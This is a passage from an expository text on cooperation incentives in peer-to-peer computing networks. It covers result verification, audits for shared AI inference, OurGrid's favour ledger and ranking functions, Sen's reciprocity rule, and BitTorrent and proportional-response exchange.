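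Some results are easy to check. If the task is to find the key to an encrypted message, the borrower can try the key. OurGrid initially left such checks to each application. For other tasks, the borrower usually relies on duplicate execution, sending the same task to two lenders. If their answers differ, a third lender runs the task and the borrower accepts the majority answer. Suppose each result has a 10% chance of being false and, in the worst case, all false answers agree. The borrower then accepts a false answer 2.8% of the time, and each task is run 2.18 times on average. If 1% of results are false, the borrower accepts a false answer for about one task in 3,400. If 30% are false, it does so for 22% of tasks. Sarmenta's *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* similarly reports that voting cuts errors exponentially as the number of copies rises, but works poorly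 when there are many saboteurs and requires doing all the work at least twice.

Running every borrowed task twice is a heavy burden on a network already short of capacity. In the four-lab network with everyone lending, each lab needs 160 processor-hours a day and borrows 120. Duplication leaves it with only 60 hours of useful work, which lowers its satisfaction from 0.75 to 0.38. It also doubles what lenders give up for each useful result. With v at 0.1 and half the peers free-riding, the highest free-rider share at which lending is still worthwhile falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

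Probe tasks use less computing time. The borrower mixes in some tasks whose answers it already knows and stops dealing with any lender that gets one wrong. If a tenth of the tasks are probes, and lenders can't recognise them, the borrower accepts an average of about nine false results from a cheat before a probe exposes it. This average is the same whether the lender fakes every task or one in a hundred, because each faked task has the same one-in-ten chance of being a probe. Nine false results are 9% of the first 100 tasks but 0.09% of the first 10,000, so probes are most useful in long relationships. In the four-lab network, using probes would leave each lab with 108 useful hours a day and a satisfaction of 0.68. A cheat that can return under a new identity can pass off about nine more false results, on average, each time it does so.

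A borrower that uses relative accounting can combine the two kinds of check by sending the lender copies of tasks it already runs at home. The copies serve as probes of the lender's honesty, and comparing run times on identical work removes the error caused by unequal tasks.

Sarmenta's third method, credibility-based fault tolerance, estimates how likely each result is to be false and uses that to decide which tasks to run again. Suppose one lender in ten is a saboteur that fakes half its results. A result from an unknown lender then has a 5% chance of being false. A saboteur passes three probes only one time in eight, so the chance drops to 0.7% for a lender that has passed three. A borrower that can tolerate 1% would run a newcomer's tasks twice and accept single results once the newcomer had passed its third probe. Most of the checking is then done on new lenders. Oliveira (2007), writing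 on grids that anyone may join, reports Sarmenta's finding that using such reputations in scheduling can give high confidence with less replication than ordinary voting.

### AI inference

All of these checks are weaker for inference, the running of a trained AI model to answer a request. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, contrast inference with Bitcoin, where finding a valid block takes enormous computation and checking it takes almost none. Checking a language model's answer takes about as much computation as producing it. Two honest runs can also give different answers, because the hardware differs or because the server processed the request alongside different ones, so a mismatch between duplicates proves little. A cheat can also run a smaller model that needs less computation and still gives plausible answers to most requests. WWW.Serve, a network for sharing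 model servers, tests quality through contests between servers.

Lin and Zhang propose the Open Inference Market, a paid network that aims to make cheating unprofitable without checking most of the work. The network holds each payment for a period such as seven days before releasing it. After the worker (the machine's owner) delivers its answer and signs a receipt, a public random number determines whether an auditor will repeat the job, so the worker can't behave well only when someone is checking. If the audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all the payments still on hold.

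Let r be the payment for a job, λ the number of jobs a worker does per day, W the holding period in days, a the chance of an audit and d the chance that an audit detects cheating. An established worker has rλW on hold. Cheating on one job saves it at most r, because honest work would otherwise not be profitable. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

a × d × rλW ≥ r, or a ≥ 1/(dλW).

The expected number of audits per day is aλ, so the minimum is 1/(dW), which does not depend on λ. A worker that does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so each job needs only a tenth of the chance of an audit. With d = 0.9 and W = 7, the minimum is 0.16 audits per worker per day, or one job in 1,260 for a worker doing 200 a day and one in 126,000 for a worker doing 20,000. Lin and Zhang double this minimum for safety, to about 0.32 audits per worker per day. The total number of audits needed grows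 with the number of workers but not with the number of jobs.

New workers have no payments on hold yet, so auditors must check almost all their first jobs. In the same example, a newcomer needs between 16 and 26 audits, depending on how busy it is, before its held payments reach their full level. A cheat that rejoins under a new name has to go through this again.

The weak point is the auditor's accuracy, because an honest worker also loses everything on hold if the auditor wrongly finds that it cheated. Even at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, an honest worker's expected loss as a share of income is the false-alarm rate divided by d. If workers will accept a loss of 1% and d is 0.9, the false-alarm rate must be at most 0.9%. A longer holding period doesn't help, because it increases the penalty for both honest and dishonest workers.

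Nobody yet knows whether auditors can reach this level across mixed hardware. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to BeeNet, a live network with a similar scheme, with the models set to always pick the most likely next word. Each of the two models they tried gave identical answers to repeated requests. But every request ran on the same type of graphics card, and 16 requests are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate near 1%. They calculated their deterrence result from example values, assuming that auditors don't collude with workers, that the operator handles payments honestly, and that a cheat has no other way to gain, such as selling users' prompts.

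A favour-exchange network has no payments to withhold, but if computer A catches computer B returning a false result, A can cancel all the favours it owes B. Suppose A owes B the equivalent of 100 tasks and detects 90% of the false results it checks. Checking one in 90 of B's results is then enough to deter B from cheating. If A owes B only two tasks, it must check more than half of B's results. Repaying favours therefore has a drawback for A, because it leaves B with less to lose by cheating.

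## Keeping the ledger and ranking those who ask

Once a peer can put a number on each favour, it needs rules for storing those numbers and for choosing between borrowers. Under the Network of Favors, each peer keeps a ledger with two totals for every partner. A's entry for B consists of R, the total value of the favours A has received from B, and G, the total value of the favours A has given to B. At eight bytes a number, the totals for 1,000 partners take up 16 kilobytes.

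A uses R and G to compute a score for B, called B's local ranking. A uses the score only when several peers want the same machine, so it affects who gets the machine but not whether A lends it.

### From request to ledger entry

*Equitable resource sharing in grid-based computing environments* (Ferreira de Andrade, Filho and colleagues, 2005), a patent application by OurGrid's designers, describes the protocol message by message. Andrade's dissertation adds pseudocode for both sides. The steps are as follows.

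1. A user's program tells the lab's own peer what its tasks need, such as a particular operating system. The peer broadcasts this description to the network.
2. Every peer that receives the request checks whether it owns suitable machines, even if they are busy at the moment. If it does, it puts the request on a waiting list. It keeps one list for its own users and another for outsiders.
3. When a machine becomes free, the peer looks first for a request from its own users. If it has none that the machine can serve, it goes down the outsiders' list in order of local ranking and takes the first request that the machine can serve.
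4. The lender offers the machine to the chosen borrower, which replies with tasks. If no tasks arrive in time, the lender deletes the request and returns to its lists.
5. After each completed task, the lender adds the value of the work to G in its entry for the borrower. When the results arrive, the borrower adds its own valuation to R in its entry for the lender.
6. The lender keeps asking for more tasks until the borrower runs out or stops answering, or until the lender prefers to serve someone with a higher ranking.

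After the first broadcast, lenders approach borrowers, so a borrower doesn't have to keep track of which machines are idle. Because the totals change after every task, a borrower with a large job moves down its lenders' lists while the job is still running. Each site decides how to order its own users, for example by putting whoever has used the least first.

According to Andrade, the OurGrid software departs from this design by giving the borrower direct access to the processor instead of having the lender run the task. The borrower can then check that the machine is still responding and send the data for its next task while the current one runs.

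### Why strangers get idle machines

Step 3 sets no minimum ranking, so "resource donation always happens," as Cirne and colleagues write. A stranger or a known free-rider gets the machine if nobody else is asking for it.

One reason, as Ferreira de Andrade and colleagues point out, is that unused processor cycles go to waste, so serving a free-rider when nobody else is asking takes nothing from contributors. The lender takes on the same small burden as with any loan, and the borrower gains.

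The other reason is that every ledger starts empty. If all peers required a positive ranking before they lent, nobody would make the first loan. Andrade describes the same difficulty for a single newcomer, which must lend to show that it is a collaborator and borrow to find out which other peers are. A network with a minimum ranking would have to give each newcomer starting credit. That would require an extra mechanism, and a free-rider could collect the credit again under each new name.

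Lai and colleagues had earlier analysed a rule that does allow refusals. Under their rule, A grants B's request with a probability equal to the fraction of A's past requests that B has granted. Andrade and colleagues object that this can waste capacity. Suppose B granted only three of A's ten requests because other peers were competing for its machines. If A later has an idle machine and only B asks for it, A would leave it idle 70% of the time, although B did nothing wrong.

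As the analysis of famine and glut showed, lending to all comers works as an incentive only while machines are scarce.

### Four ranking functions

Andrade and colleagues require a ranking function to rise when B does A a favour, to fall when A does B one, and to be zero if the two have never dealt with each other. They consider four functions.

| Function | B's local ranking in A's ledger |
|---|---|
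| Plain balance | R − G |
| Floored balance | max(0, R − G) |
| Floored balance with logarithm | max(0, R − G + log R) |
| Floored balance with square root | max(0, R − G + √R) |

Suppose lab A has received 100 processor-hours from B and given it 103. C has just joined, so A has no record of it. D is a free-rider that has taken 40 processor-hours from A and given nothing. B, C and D now request the same machine. Using natural logarithms, A ranks them as follows.

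| Function | B | C | D | Who gets the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain balance | −3 | 0 | −40 | C |
| Floored balance | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of the three |
| Floored balance with logarithm | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Floored balance with square root | 7 | 0 | 0 | B |

The plain balance ranks a stranger above B, a partner that has lent 100 hours and owes only three. The floored balance ties them, and A can break the tie at random. Only the functions with a history term, log R or √R, rank B first.

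### Why the ranking stops at zero

The plain balance has the advantage of recording D's debt. After a single unreturned favour, A ranks D below every stranger and gives it nothing more while anyone with a better record is asking. But D can escape the debt by leaving and rejoining under a new name, which is called identity-changing or whitewashing. Its balance then rises from −40 to 0, which puts it ahead of B. Anyone can join OurGrid without permission, and its designers did not want to add admission checks that would slow its growth.

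With a floor at zero, D's ranking is 0 under both its old name and a new one. Andrade and colleagues took the idea from Yamagishi and Matsuda's experiments with an online auction market. As Andrade recounts, a reputation system with negative scores worked well at first, but the market soon filled with dishonest dealers who kept returning as newcomers. When scores could not fall below zero, the dealers' honesty and the quality of the goods improved steadily.

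The drawback is that A now treats an honest newcomer no better than a known free-rider. *Reputation Lending for Virtual Communities* (Garg, Montresor and Battiti, 2005) describes the general dilemma: trusting new entrants gives misbehaving peers a reason to change identity regularly, but distrusting new entrants makes it hard for them to get started. The Network of Favors takes the second approach, but its ranking restricts only who may borrow. A newcomer with idle machines can therefore get started by offering them on its first day, and a lab that always has a use for more processors will accept.

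The floored balance also does not reflect cooperation that has evened out. If A and B have each lent the other 1,000 hours, A gives B a ranking of 0, the same as C and D. A ranks B above them only while it owes B something. If two collaborators' dealings are uneven, however, the one in debt ranks the other above all strangers.

### Adding a history term

The history term lets a partner go somewhat into debt before it ranks no higher than a stranger. The debt limit depends on how much the partner has lent in the past.

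| Received from B | Debt B can run up before it ties with strangers, using ln R | The same, using √R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |

The logarithm and the square root both grow more slowly than R, so that newcomers can catch up. If an old partner has lent A 1,000 hours and borrowed 1,000, a newcomer that has borrowed nothing overtakes it after lending about 5 hours under the logarithm, or about 27 under the square root. If the history term were R itself, the newcomer would have to lend 500.

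The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the designer has to define a stranger's history term as zero. Very small favours are also a problem, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A peer that has lent half an hour and borrowed nothing would score 0.5 − 0.69, which the floor raises to 0, so it would get no credit for its first favour. Using log(1 + R) solves both problems and barely changes the score of an established partner.

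The base of the logarithm also matters, and Andrade and colleagues don't specify it. In the example, natural logarithms give B a ranking of 1.6, but base 10 gives −3 + 2 = −1, which the floor raises to zero, so B ties with C. The unit matters as well. If A keeps its ledger in minutes, it has received 6,000 from B and given 6,180. The logarithm then offsets only 8.7 minutes of B's 180-minute debt and the square root only 77, so B ties with C under both. Designers who adopt a history term should therefore decide how much debt to allow old partners, then choose the unit and formula together.

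### How long to keep an entry

Andrade and colleagues note that a peer needs to keep entries only for partners whose ranking is above zero. This saves space and removes a remaining reason to change identity. Suppose D has taken 40 hours from A and then gives A 30. If A has kept the old totals, D's ranking stays at its floor of 0. If D had rejoined under a new name before lending, its ranking would be 30. Cirne and colleagues are right that rejoining cannot raise a peer's ranking, but if old totals are kept, it can make the ranking rise sooner afterwards. If A deletes D's entry when the ranking reaches zero, D gains nothing from a new name. A loses very little by forgetting the debt, since D could have escaped it by rejoining anyway.

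For entries with a positive ranking, the opposite question arises of whether old favours should expire. Gkorou notes that reputation systems such as eBay's let users draw on only the last one or six months of records. Otherwise a trader could behave well for years and then use its reputation to cheat. But Gkorou finds such a window inefficient in systems that rely on records of interactions, because it deletes important information about the most reputable members.

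The Network of Favors needs a time window less than a feedback-score system does, because borrowing lowers a peer's ranking. A partner that has lent 1,000 hours more than it has borrowed can stop lending and draw on its credit, but when its ranking falls to that of a stranger, it has only taken back what it gave. If the ranking includes a history term, the partner can take slightly more, about 7 extra hours on 1,000 with the natural logarithm. Expiring old favours would also penalise a lab that lends all year and needs to borrow only once.

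### The 2004 simulations

Andrade and colleagues compared the functions in simulated networks of 100 peers. In each turn, every peer wanted to borrow with probability ρ. A collaborator that wasn't borrowing lent all its capacity to one borrower, chosen by local ranking, while a free-rider that wasn't borrowing did nothing. Both ρ and the proportion of free-riders, f, ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. Because the free-rider share ε varied widely from turn to turn, the researchers averaged it over the preceding 50 turns.

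When free-riders kept the same identity throughout, even the plain balance let lenders gradually identify them, and ε became very small. A larger f raised ε at the start but did not significantly affect how long identification took. A larger ρ slowed identification, because only lending distinguishes collaborators from free-riders, and a collaborator that borrows in three turns out of four looks much like a free-rider.

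The plain balance failed when free-riders took a new identity every turn. ε stayed close to f, about the same as if lenders had chosen at random. With the three floored functions, ε was below f/3 after turn 100 in every simulated scenario. Free-riders who made up half the peers, for example, received less than 17% of the capacity lent. By the payoff condition given earlier, ε < (1 − v)f, lending is then worthwhile as long as the lender gives up less than two-thirds of what the borrower gains from a favour.

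The history term reduced ε further, and the logarithm and square root gave very similar results. Under the floored functions, ρ also no longer had a significant effect. Andrade and colleagues suggest this is because a lender avoids free-riders in a given turn if it recognises even one collaborator among those asking.

A rough calculation shows how quickly that becomes possible. With f and ρ both at 0.5, about 50 peers are borrowing in any turn. If lenders chose at random, a collaborator would help any particular fellow collaborator once in 200 turns on average. Each has 49 others that might help it, so it would receive a favour about every four turns. By turn 100 it would have received help from about 19 of them, and about ten of those would be asking at any moment.

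In a network of 1,000 peers, the same calculation gives about 24 known helpers and 12 asking. This may be why Andrade, using the plain balance, found no significant difference between networks of 100, 500 and 1,000 peers. The simulated collaborators always followed the rules, so the simulations tested whether lenders could recognise one another but not whether an owner would find it worthwhile to keep lending. Andrade's finding is therefore consistent with the earlier warning that large networks can fail because the same two peers seldom meet.

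The simulated free-riders also asked no more often than anyone else. Cirne and colleagues later ran a harsher test in which free-riders requested every available processor in every turn, while each collaborator was equally likely to lend or to borrow. If half the peers free-ride under these conditions, they make up about two-thirds of those asking. ε again became very small once the network had settled. But every peer in the simulation knew the exact value of each favour, so the test did not cover the ledger and the accounting method together.

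### Whether lenders get back what they give

To see whether collaborators also treated one another fairly, Andrade and colleagues gave peers capacities spread evenly between 1 and 19 units and made half of them free-riders. After 3,000 turns, the collaborators' fairness ratios were close to 1 under both the plain and the floored balance, so a collaborator that lent ten times as much as another got back about ten times as much.

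These ratios also provide a check on ε. Collaborators can receive only what other collaborators lend, so their fairness ratio as a group is 1 − ε. In the four-lab example with D free-riding and no ranking, ε was 0.33, so A, B and C together got back 0.67 of what they lent. Ratios close to 1 therefore mean that free-riders were getting almost nothing by the end.

With the logarithmic history term, the ratios still centred on 1 but were more spread out, and running the simulation for longer did not narrow the spread. Lenders sometimes preferred an old partner to a newer one to which they owed more. Andrade describes the result as something like social circles, and sees both benefits and drawbacks. A peer that returns false results would find it hard to spread its cheating thinly over many victims, because it would first have to lend a lot to get into each circle, but honest newcomers would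 face the same obstacle. The 2006 version of OurGrid used the floored balance without a history term, which is also the easier starting point for a new network. A history term is worth adding if established partners keep losing machines to strangers.

Fairness also depends on competition for machines. In earlier simulations without free-riders, reproduced in Andrade's dissertation, fairness ratios always settled at 1 when all peers were equally likely to lend, but did not settle in networks of ten peers that differed widely in how often they lent. In those networks, the peer that had lent least could end up with the highest ratio, because in some turns only light contributors asked, so they got the machines. The heaviest lenders still had priority whenever they asked, but they didn't ask often enough to use up their credit. Ratios in a small network can therefore be lopsided even if every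 peer ranks correctly.

### What local records gain and cost

With purely local records, A may rank B highly while C ranks it at zero, and nobody reconciles the two. The main benefit is that lies about third parties have no effect.

Systems that do combine reports need protection against such lies. Andrade and colleagues describe two such systems from the same period. In P2PRep, a peer asks others to vote on a stranger, looks for clusters of voters that may be colluding, and uses a shared cryptographic system to verify who took part in each transaction. In EigenRep, several randomly assigned "mother peers" compute and store a global score for each member, and other members find these peers through a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many machines. A peer with a local ledger needs neither arrangement and can look up a ranking without sending a message.

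In 2006, when OurGrid had about a dozen labs and a few hundred machines, its peers still found one another by registering with a central service. Cirne and colleagues acknowledged that this service would not scale and were replacing it with a decentralised one. If a central service fails, peers may be unable to find new partners, but they keep their ledgers.

Peers learn slowly because they ignore each other's reports, so a free-rider can take a first favour from every lender in turn. Andrade and colleagues caution that the scheme might not work well in a network with many newcomers, such as BitTorrent, whose users often leave soon after finishing a download. They expected computing grids to be far more stable. In the simulations, the bound of f/3 applied only after 100 turns, which is a rough guide to how long peers need to stay. If most left after 50, lenders would spend much of their time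 dealing with strangers, and a collaborator would often leave before anyone had repaid it.

The developers of Free Haven, an anonymous publishing network, judged this risk differently. They considered purely local reputations but rejected them because they thought malicious newcomers would have too much opportunity. OurGrid's designers had themselves expected a centralised scheme to do much better than theirs, but the difference was small in most cases in the comparison with a perfect ranking described earlier. However, they made that comparison after the ledgers had filled, so it doesn't cover the learning period, when shared information would help most.

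### Preventing impersonation

A peer can gain by impersonating one with a higher ranking. If D can pass itself off as B, it can use B's credit, and A will record the favours against B. A therefore needs to verify that a request in B's name comes from the same peer that earned the credit.

Public-key cryptography provides this without any outside authority. B generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives A the public one when they first deal with each other. When a request later arrives in B's name, A encrypts a random number with B's public key and sends it as a challenge. Only the holder of the private key can decrypt the number and send it back, so D cannot answer even if it knows B's public key.

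In the design by Andrade and colleagues, each peer creates a new pair of keys for every new partner. In the version that Cirne and colleagues describe, a peer picks a public key to identify itself to the others. Separate keys don't harm the ledger, because A and C never exchange information about B and so don't need to identify it by the same key. Neither version needs certificates, which in other systems tie a key to a named person or organisation, because A only needs to confirm that B is the same peer as before.

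For the same reason, keys cannot stop a lab from changing its identity. D can generate a new pair in a moment and return as a stranger, but the zero floor makes this pointless. A lab also has to protect its private key. If it loses the key, it can no longer prove that the credit is its own, and a thief who copies the key can spend that credit until the lab warns its partners.

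## Deciding whether to help and how to divide capacity

Under the Network of Favors, owners never refuse a request for an idle machine, and they lend each machine to one borrower at a time. An owner whose own work slows down when others borrow needs a way to refuse. A lender with easily divided capacity, such as an internet connection, can serve several borrowers at once and must decide how much each one gets. Multi-agent systems research, BitTorrent and the theory of exchange markets each provide a rule for one of these cases.

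### Objections to tit-for-tat

Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, gave several reasons why tit-for-tat suits real exchanges poorly. In Axelrod's tournaments, both players chose at the same time and the stakes never changed. In practice, one side usually does the work while the other benefits, and favours differ in size. Suppose A once spent five minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop, and now wants a lift to the airport that will take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat B agrees, because A helped last time. If A wants another lift the next day, before B has needed anything, B agrees again. Tit-for-tat includes no measure of work, so A can get four hours of B's time in return for a five-minute errand.

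The first move is also arbitrary. Axelrod's version starts by helping, so two players who use it help each other indefinitely. If both players start by refusing instead, the same copying rule means they never help each other.

### Helping with a probability

Sen's alternative is for the helper to keep a balance with each partner and agree to a request with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp((C − βC_avg − B)/τ)).

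C is the cost of this favour to the helper, and C_avg is the average cost of the helper's tasks. B is the helper's balance with the requester, which is what it has gained from the requester minus what it has spent on them. The constant β sets how readily the helper accepts requests from strangers, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes with cost and balance.

With β = 0.5, τ = 0.75 and C_avg = 4, the probabilities are as follows.

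| Cost of the favour (C) | Helper has spent 2 more than it gained (B = −2) | No history (B = 0) | Helper has gained 2 more than it spent (B = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

A stranger therefore has a good chance of getting a small favour and little chance of getting a large one. The chance is exactly one half when the favour costs βC_avg, which is 2 here. If τ is very small, the helper agrees when C is below βC_avg + B and refuses when it is above. In effect, every stranger starts with a credit line of βC_avg, which then grows or shrinks with the balance.

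Sen credits chance with breaking the deadlock in which nobody helps first. The credit line alone would largely break it, since even a fixed limit allows favours costing less than 2. Chance occasionally allows a larger favour, which can start an exchange between two peers that never need small ones.

Free-riders soon use up their credit. If a free-rider keeps asking the same helper for favours of size 1, each request has a 79% chance of success until it gets the first favour. The chance per request then falls to 50% for the second favour, 21% for the third and 6% for the fourth. Getting the fifth would take about 56 requests on average.

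The parameter τ has the same unit as the costs. If the figures above are in hours and a designer converts the ledger to minutes, τ must change from 0.75 to 45. Otherwise a stranger's chance of receiving a three-hour favour falls from 21% to practically zero.

### The package-delivery experiments

Sen tested the rule on simulated couriers. Up to 100 agents worked from one depot, and each delivered its packets one at a time to addresses up to three units away along one of four roads. The cost of a trip was twice the distance. Before leaving, an agent could ask another agent taking the same road to carry its packet. If both addresses were three units away, the carrier had an extra cost of 3 and the requester saved 6. Agents asked for help only when the saving was greater than the carrier's extra cost. Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, and the average trip cost is 4 if addresses are spread evenly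 over the three distances, so the table above applies to these couriers.

Agents that always helped one another used about a third less effort than agents that worked alone. Groups that used Sen's rule did almost as well, and the gap narrowed as the number of agents rose from 25 to 100. These groups fell slightly short because a helper sometimes refused a favour that would have reduced the group's total effort, if the requester already owed it a lot.

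Sen then added selfish agents, which asked for help but never gave it. With 100 agents and 500 deliveries each, selfish agents did better than agents working alone but worse than reciprocators. With 25 selfish agents in the group, reciprocators did clearly better when there were many deliveries, but selfish agents did better when there were only a few, because they could get help with most of their packets from reciprocators they hadn't yet exploited.

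A rough calculation in the paper explains the reversal. A selfish agent can get only a limited amount out of each reciprocator, so its total gain depends on how many reciprocators there are. Reciprocators' savings from one another grow with every delivery. If pairs meet equally often, a larger network needs more deliveries before reciprocating becomes the better strategy, because a selfish agent has more helpers to exploit once. The Network of Favors has the same weakness.

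On average, tit-for-tat agents had costs less than 5% lower than Sen's agents. But they shared the work much less evenly, because a tit-for-tat agent keeps helping a partner that seldom gets the chance to help back. Owners who see others gain from their work may leave, so a fairer division could be worth a small loss in efficiency.

Tit-for-tat agents also detected some selfish agents sooner, because they stopped helping after one refusal. Sen's rule leaves the balance unchanged after a refusal, and Sen suggests lowering it each time. In a computing network, this would penalise a lab whose machines were busy, so a refusal should count only if the lab could have helped.

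The experiments assume that every favour saves the recipient more than the helper gives up, and that both sides agree on its value. Sen expects cooperation to break down if valuations differ widely. The direction of the difference also matters. In the earlier example, labs traded processing for storage successfully because each put a high value on what it received. If each lab instead overvalued what it gave, both would think the other was in debt and start refusing to help.

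Sen's rule has another problem when applied to idle processors. The balance subtracts what the helper gave up, so a lender that loses nothing by lending never records a debt. With C = 0 and the same constants, a lender would agree to a free-rider's request 94% of the time, however often it asked. If the lender instead records the value of the work, the debt grows and the lender starts refusing, but some machines then stand idle while a borrower waits. The rule also applies to only one request at a time, so it doesn't determine which of two borrowers should get a machine. It is most useful where the lender gives up something noticeable by lending, as in private clouds. A lender could combine it with a ranking by first choosing the highest-ranked borrower and then using the rule to decide whether to help.

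*Reciprocal resource sharing in P2P environments* (Banerjee, Saha and colleagues, 2005) describes a later rule that uses more information about strangers. It combines direct and indirect reciprocity by basing the decision on what the requester has given both to the provider and to the network as a whole.

### How BitTorrent divides upload capacity

BitTorrent users download different pieces of a file at the same time, so two of them can often repay each other within seconds. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes the system's method as tit-for-tat. A peer keeps connections open to many others but uploads to only a few at a time, typically four. In the protocol's specification, *BEP 3*, choking a neighbour means notifying it that no data will be sent until it is unchoked.

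About every ten seconds, a peer compares how fast its neighbours have recently been uploading to it. If it has four slots, it gives one each to the three fastest neighbours that want its pieces. It gives the fourth to another neighbour, which it picks at random about every 30 seconds. Each slot receives an equal share of the peer's upload capacity.

The random slot lets newcomers start trading. A new peer has no pieces to upload, so it can't earn a slot until it has received its first pieces through another peer's random slot. The random slot also helps established peers find better partners, because a neighbour that receives data may start uploading in return, and may be faster than one of the peer's current three partners.

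With four slots, the random slot uses a quarter of a peer's upload capacity. Suppose 40 neighbours are waiting for it and half of them are free-riders. The free-riders then receive an eighth of the peer's capacity, so ε is 0.125. If the three fastest neighbours are collaborators, free-riders make up 20 of 43, and with v at 0.1 the population condition allows an ε of up to 0.42. The random slot alone would therefore not make free-riding worthwhile.

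But this assumes that free-riders contact no more peers than anyone else. Each of the 40 waiting neighbours receives on average 1/160 of the peer's capacity. A free-rider that connects to 160 such peers receives as much as one peer's entire upload capacity without uploading anything, and some free-riding programs do this.

Free-riders can also download from seeds, which are users who have the whole file and keep uploading it. A seed needs nothing in return, so it can't rank others by what they upload to it. *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* describes an experiment with more than 40 BitTorrent nodes in which a newer rule for seeds served all peers equally. The experiment also confirmed that the sharing incentives worked among downloaders, and that those with similar speeds tended to trade with one another. A free-rider's speed may therefore depend heavily on the number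 of seeds, which could help explain why studies of free-riding on BitTorrent disagree.

### BitTorrent as an auction

Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) that BitTorrent uses an auction rather than tit-for-tat. In their model, each peer auctions its upload capacity, and its neighbours bid by uploading to it. With four slots, the three highest bidders win and receive equal amounts.

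Suppose a peer can upload 100 kilobytes per second, and four neighbours upload to it at 40, 30, 20 and 18. The first three get 25 each, and the fourth gets nothing unless it gets the random slot. The neighbour that uploads at 40 could slow down to 19 and still receive 25, then use the other 21 to win slots with other peers.

The best reply to a tit-for-tat player is to cooperate every time, but a peer dealing with a BitTorrent user does best by uploading just enough to keep receiving uploads in return. BitTorrent therefore fails even a loose standard of fairness, under which a peer that gives more gets more. Levin and colleagues note that Cohen made this trade-off deliberately, having found that strict tit-for-tat slowed downloads too much.

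The auction model also gives peers a reason to hide what they have. Neighbours bid only while a peer holds pieces they need. If the peer reveals all its pieces, two neighbours may each download a different one and then trade with each other. A peer can prevent this by revealing one piece at a time, and only when a neighbour is about to lose interest. It chooses a piece that most other neighbours already have. In a test on PlanetLab, a research network of computers at many sites, a peer that did this kept its neighbours interested for longer and finished its download sooner. But when every peer did it, downloads took 12% longer on average. Labs have less to gain by hiding idle processors, because one generic processor can replace another.

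### Proportional response

To remove the incentive to bid as little as possible, Levin and colleagues replace the equal slots with proportional shares. Under this rule, called proportional response, a peer divides its capacity as follows:

share for B = capacity × (amount B gave last round)/(total received last round).

Suppose peer A has 10 units to lend and received 6 from B and 2 from C in the last round. A divides its units in proportion to what each peer gave, so B gets 10 × 6/8 = 7.5, C gets 10 × 2/8 = 2.5, and a peer that gave nothing gets none.

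Both B and C would now receive more by giving more. If B had given 7 instead of 6, its share would have been 7.78, a gain of 0.28. If C had given 3 instead of 2, its share would have been 3.33, a gain of 0.83. B gains less from the extra unit because it already has most of A's capacity, so it might do better to use that unit elsewhere.

Wu and Zhang proved in 2007 that if all peers follow this rule, their exchanges settle into a market equilibrium, where supply matches demand and no peer could get a better deal at the going exchange rates. The following table shows an example with three peers that can all trade with one another. They have 10, 8 and 6 units to give per round, and each starts by splitting its capacity equally between the other two.

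| Round | Received by the peer giving 10 | Received by the peer giving 8 | Received by the peer giving 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Limit | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In the first round, the smallest contributor receives the most. By the fifth round, the amount each peer receives is within about 5% of what it gives, although no peer has information about the others' capacities or their trades with each other.

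The theorem assumes that capacity is divisible and that the connections between peers don't change. It also assumes that every peer gives away its whole capacity in every round and can use everything it receives. Each peer must give something to each neighbour at the start, since the rule assigns nothing to a neighbour that gave nothing. Brânzei points out in *Exchange Markets* that a unit from a given peer must also be worth the same to everyone who receives it. Specialised hardware that only some labs can use breaks this condition.

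Brânzei describes a later version that lets peers value goods differently. Each peer earns money by selling its goods and uses it to bid for others' goods. The amounts peers receive still converge, although prices may keep cycling unless peers save part of their money each round. Kolumbus, Levy and Nisan proved that proportional response usually converges even if participants update at different times, but their proof covers only markets where buyers have fixed budgets.

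### When equilibrium is not equal exchange

Market equilibrium doesn't always give peers back as much as they contribute. Suppose B and C can each trade only with A, and all three have 10 units. B and C must give everything to A, so A receives 20 and returns 5 to each. A gets back twice what it gives, a fairness ratio of 2, while B and C each get back half, a ratio of 0.5, even though all three follow the rule exactly.

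Cheng, Deng and Li (2020) set out the general formula in *Limiting the Deviation Incentives in Resource Sharing Networks*. For any group of peers, the formula divides the total capacity of everyone they can trade with by the group's own capacity. The group with the lowest result, α, is the most constrained. Each of its members receives α times what it gives, and each of their partners receives 1/α times what it gives. The calculation then removes both sets of peers and repeats for the rest. In the example, B and C together have 20 units and their only partner has 10, so α is 0.5.

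If every peer can trade with every other, and no peer has more than half the total capacity, the formula gives each peer exactly what it contributed. A designer who wants fairness ratios near 1 should therefore ensure that small peers can reach several partners.

Hellinga, Iosifidis and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *Towards Strengthening Decentralised Exchange*, describe the equilibrium as maximising the sum, over all peers, of the value a peer contributes multiplied by the logarithm of the value it receives. The logarithm makes an extra unit count for more when it goes to a peer that has received little, though weighting by contribution means that large contributors still receive more.

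They also simulated 20 peers, all able to trade with one another, whose capacity varied randomly from round to round. They measured the distance from equilibrium after 400 rounds (lower is better).

| Peers' behaviour | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| All divide capacity proportionally | 0.002 |
| All serve only their best-reciprocating neighbour | 0.011 |
| Mixture of both rules | 0.009 |
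| Mixture, updating at different times | 0.013 |
| Mixture, with fading memory | 0.111 |
| Mixture, with fading memory and updates at different times | 0.143 |

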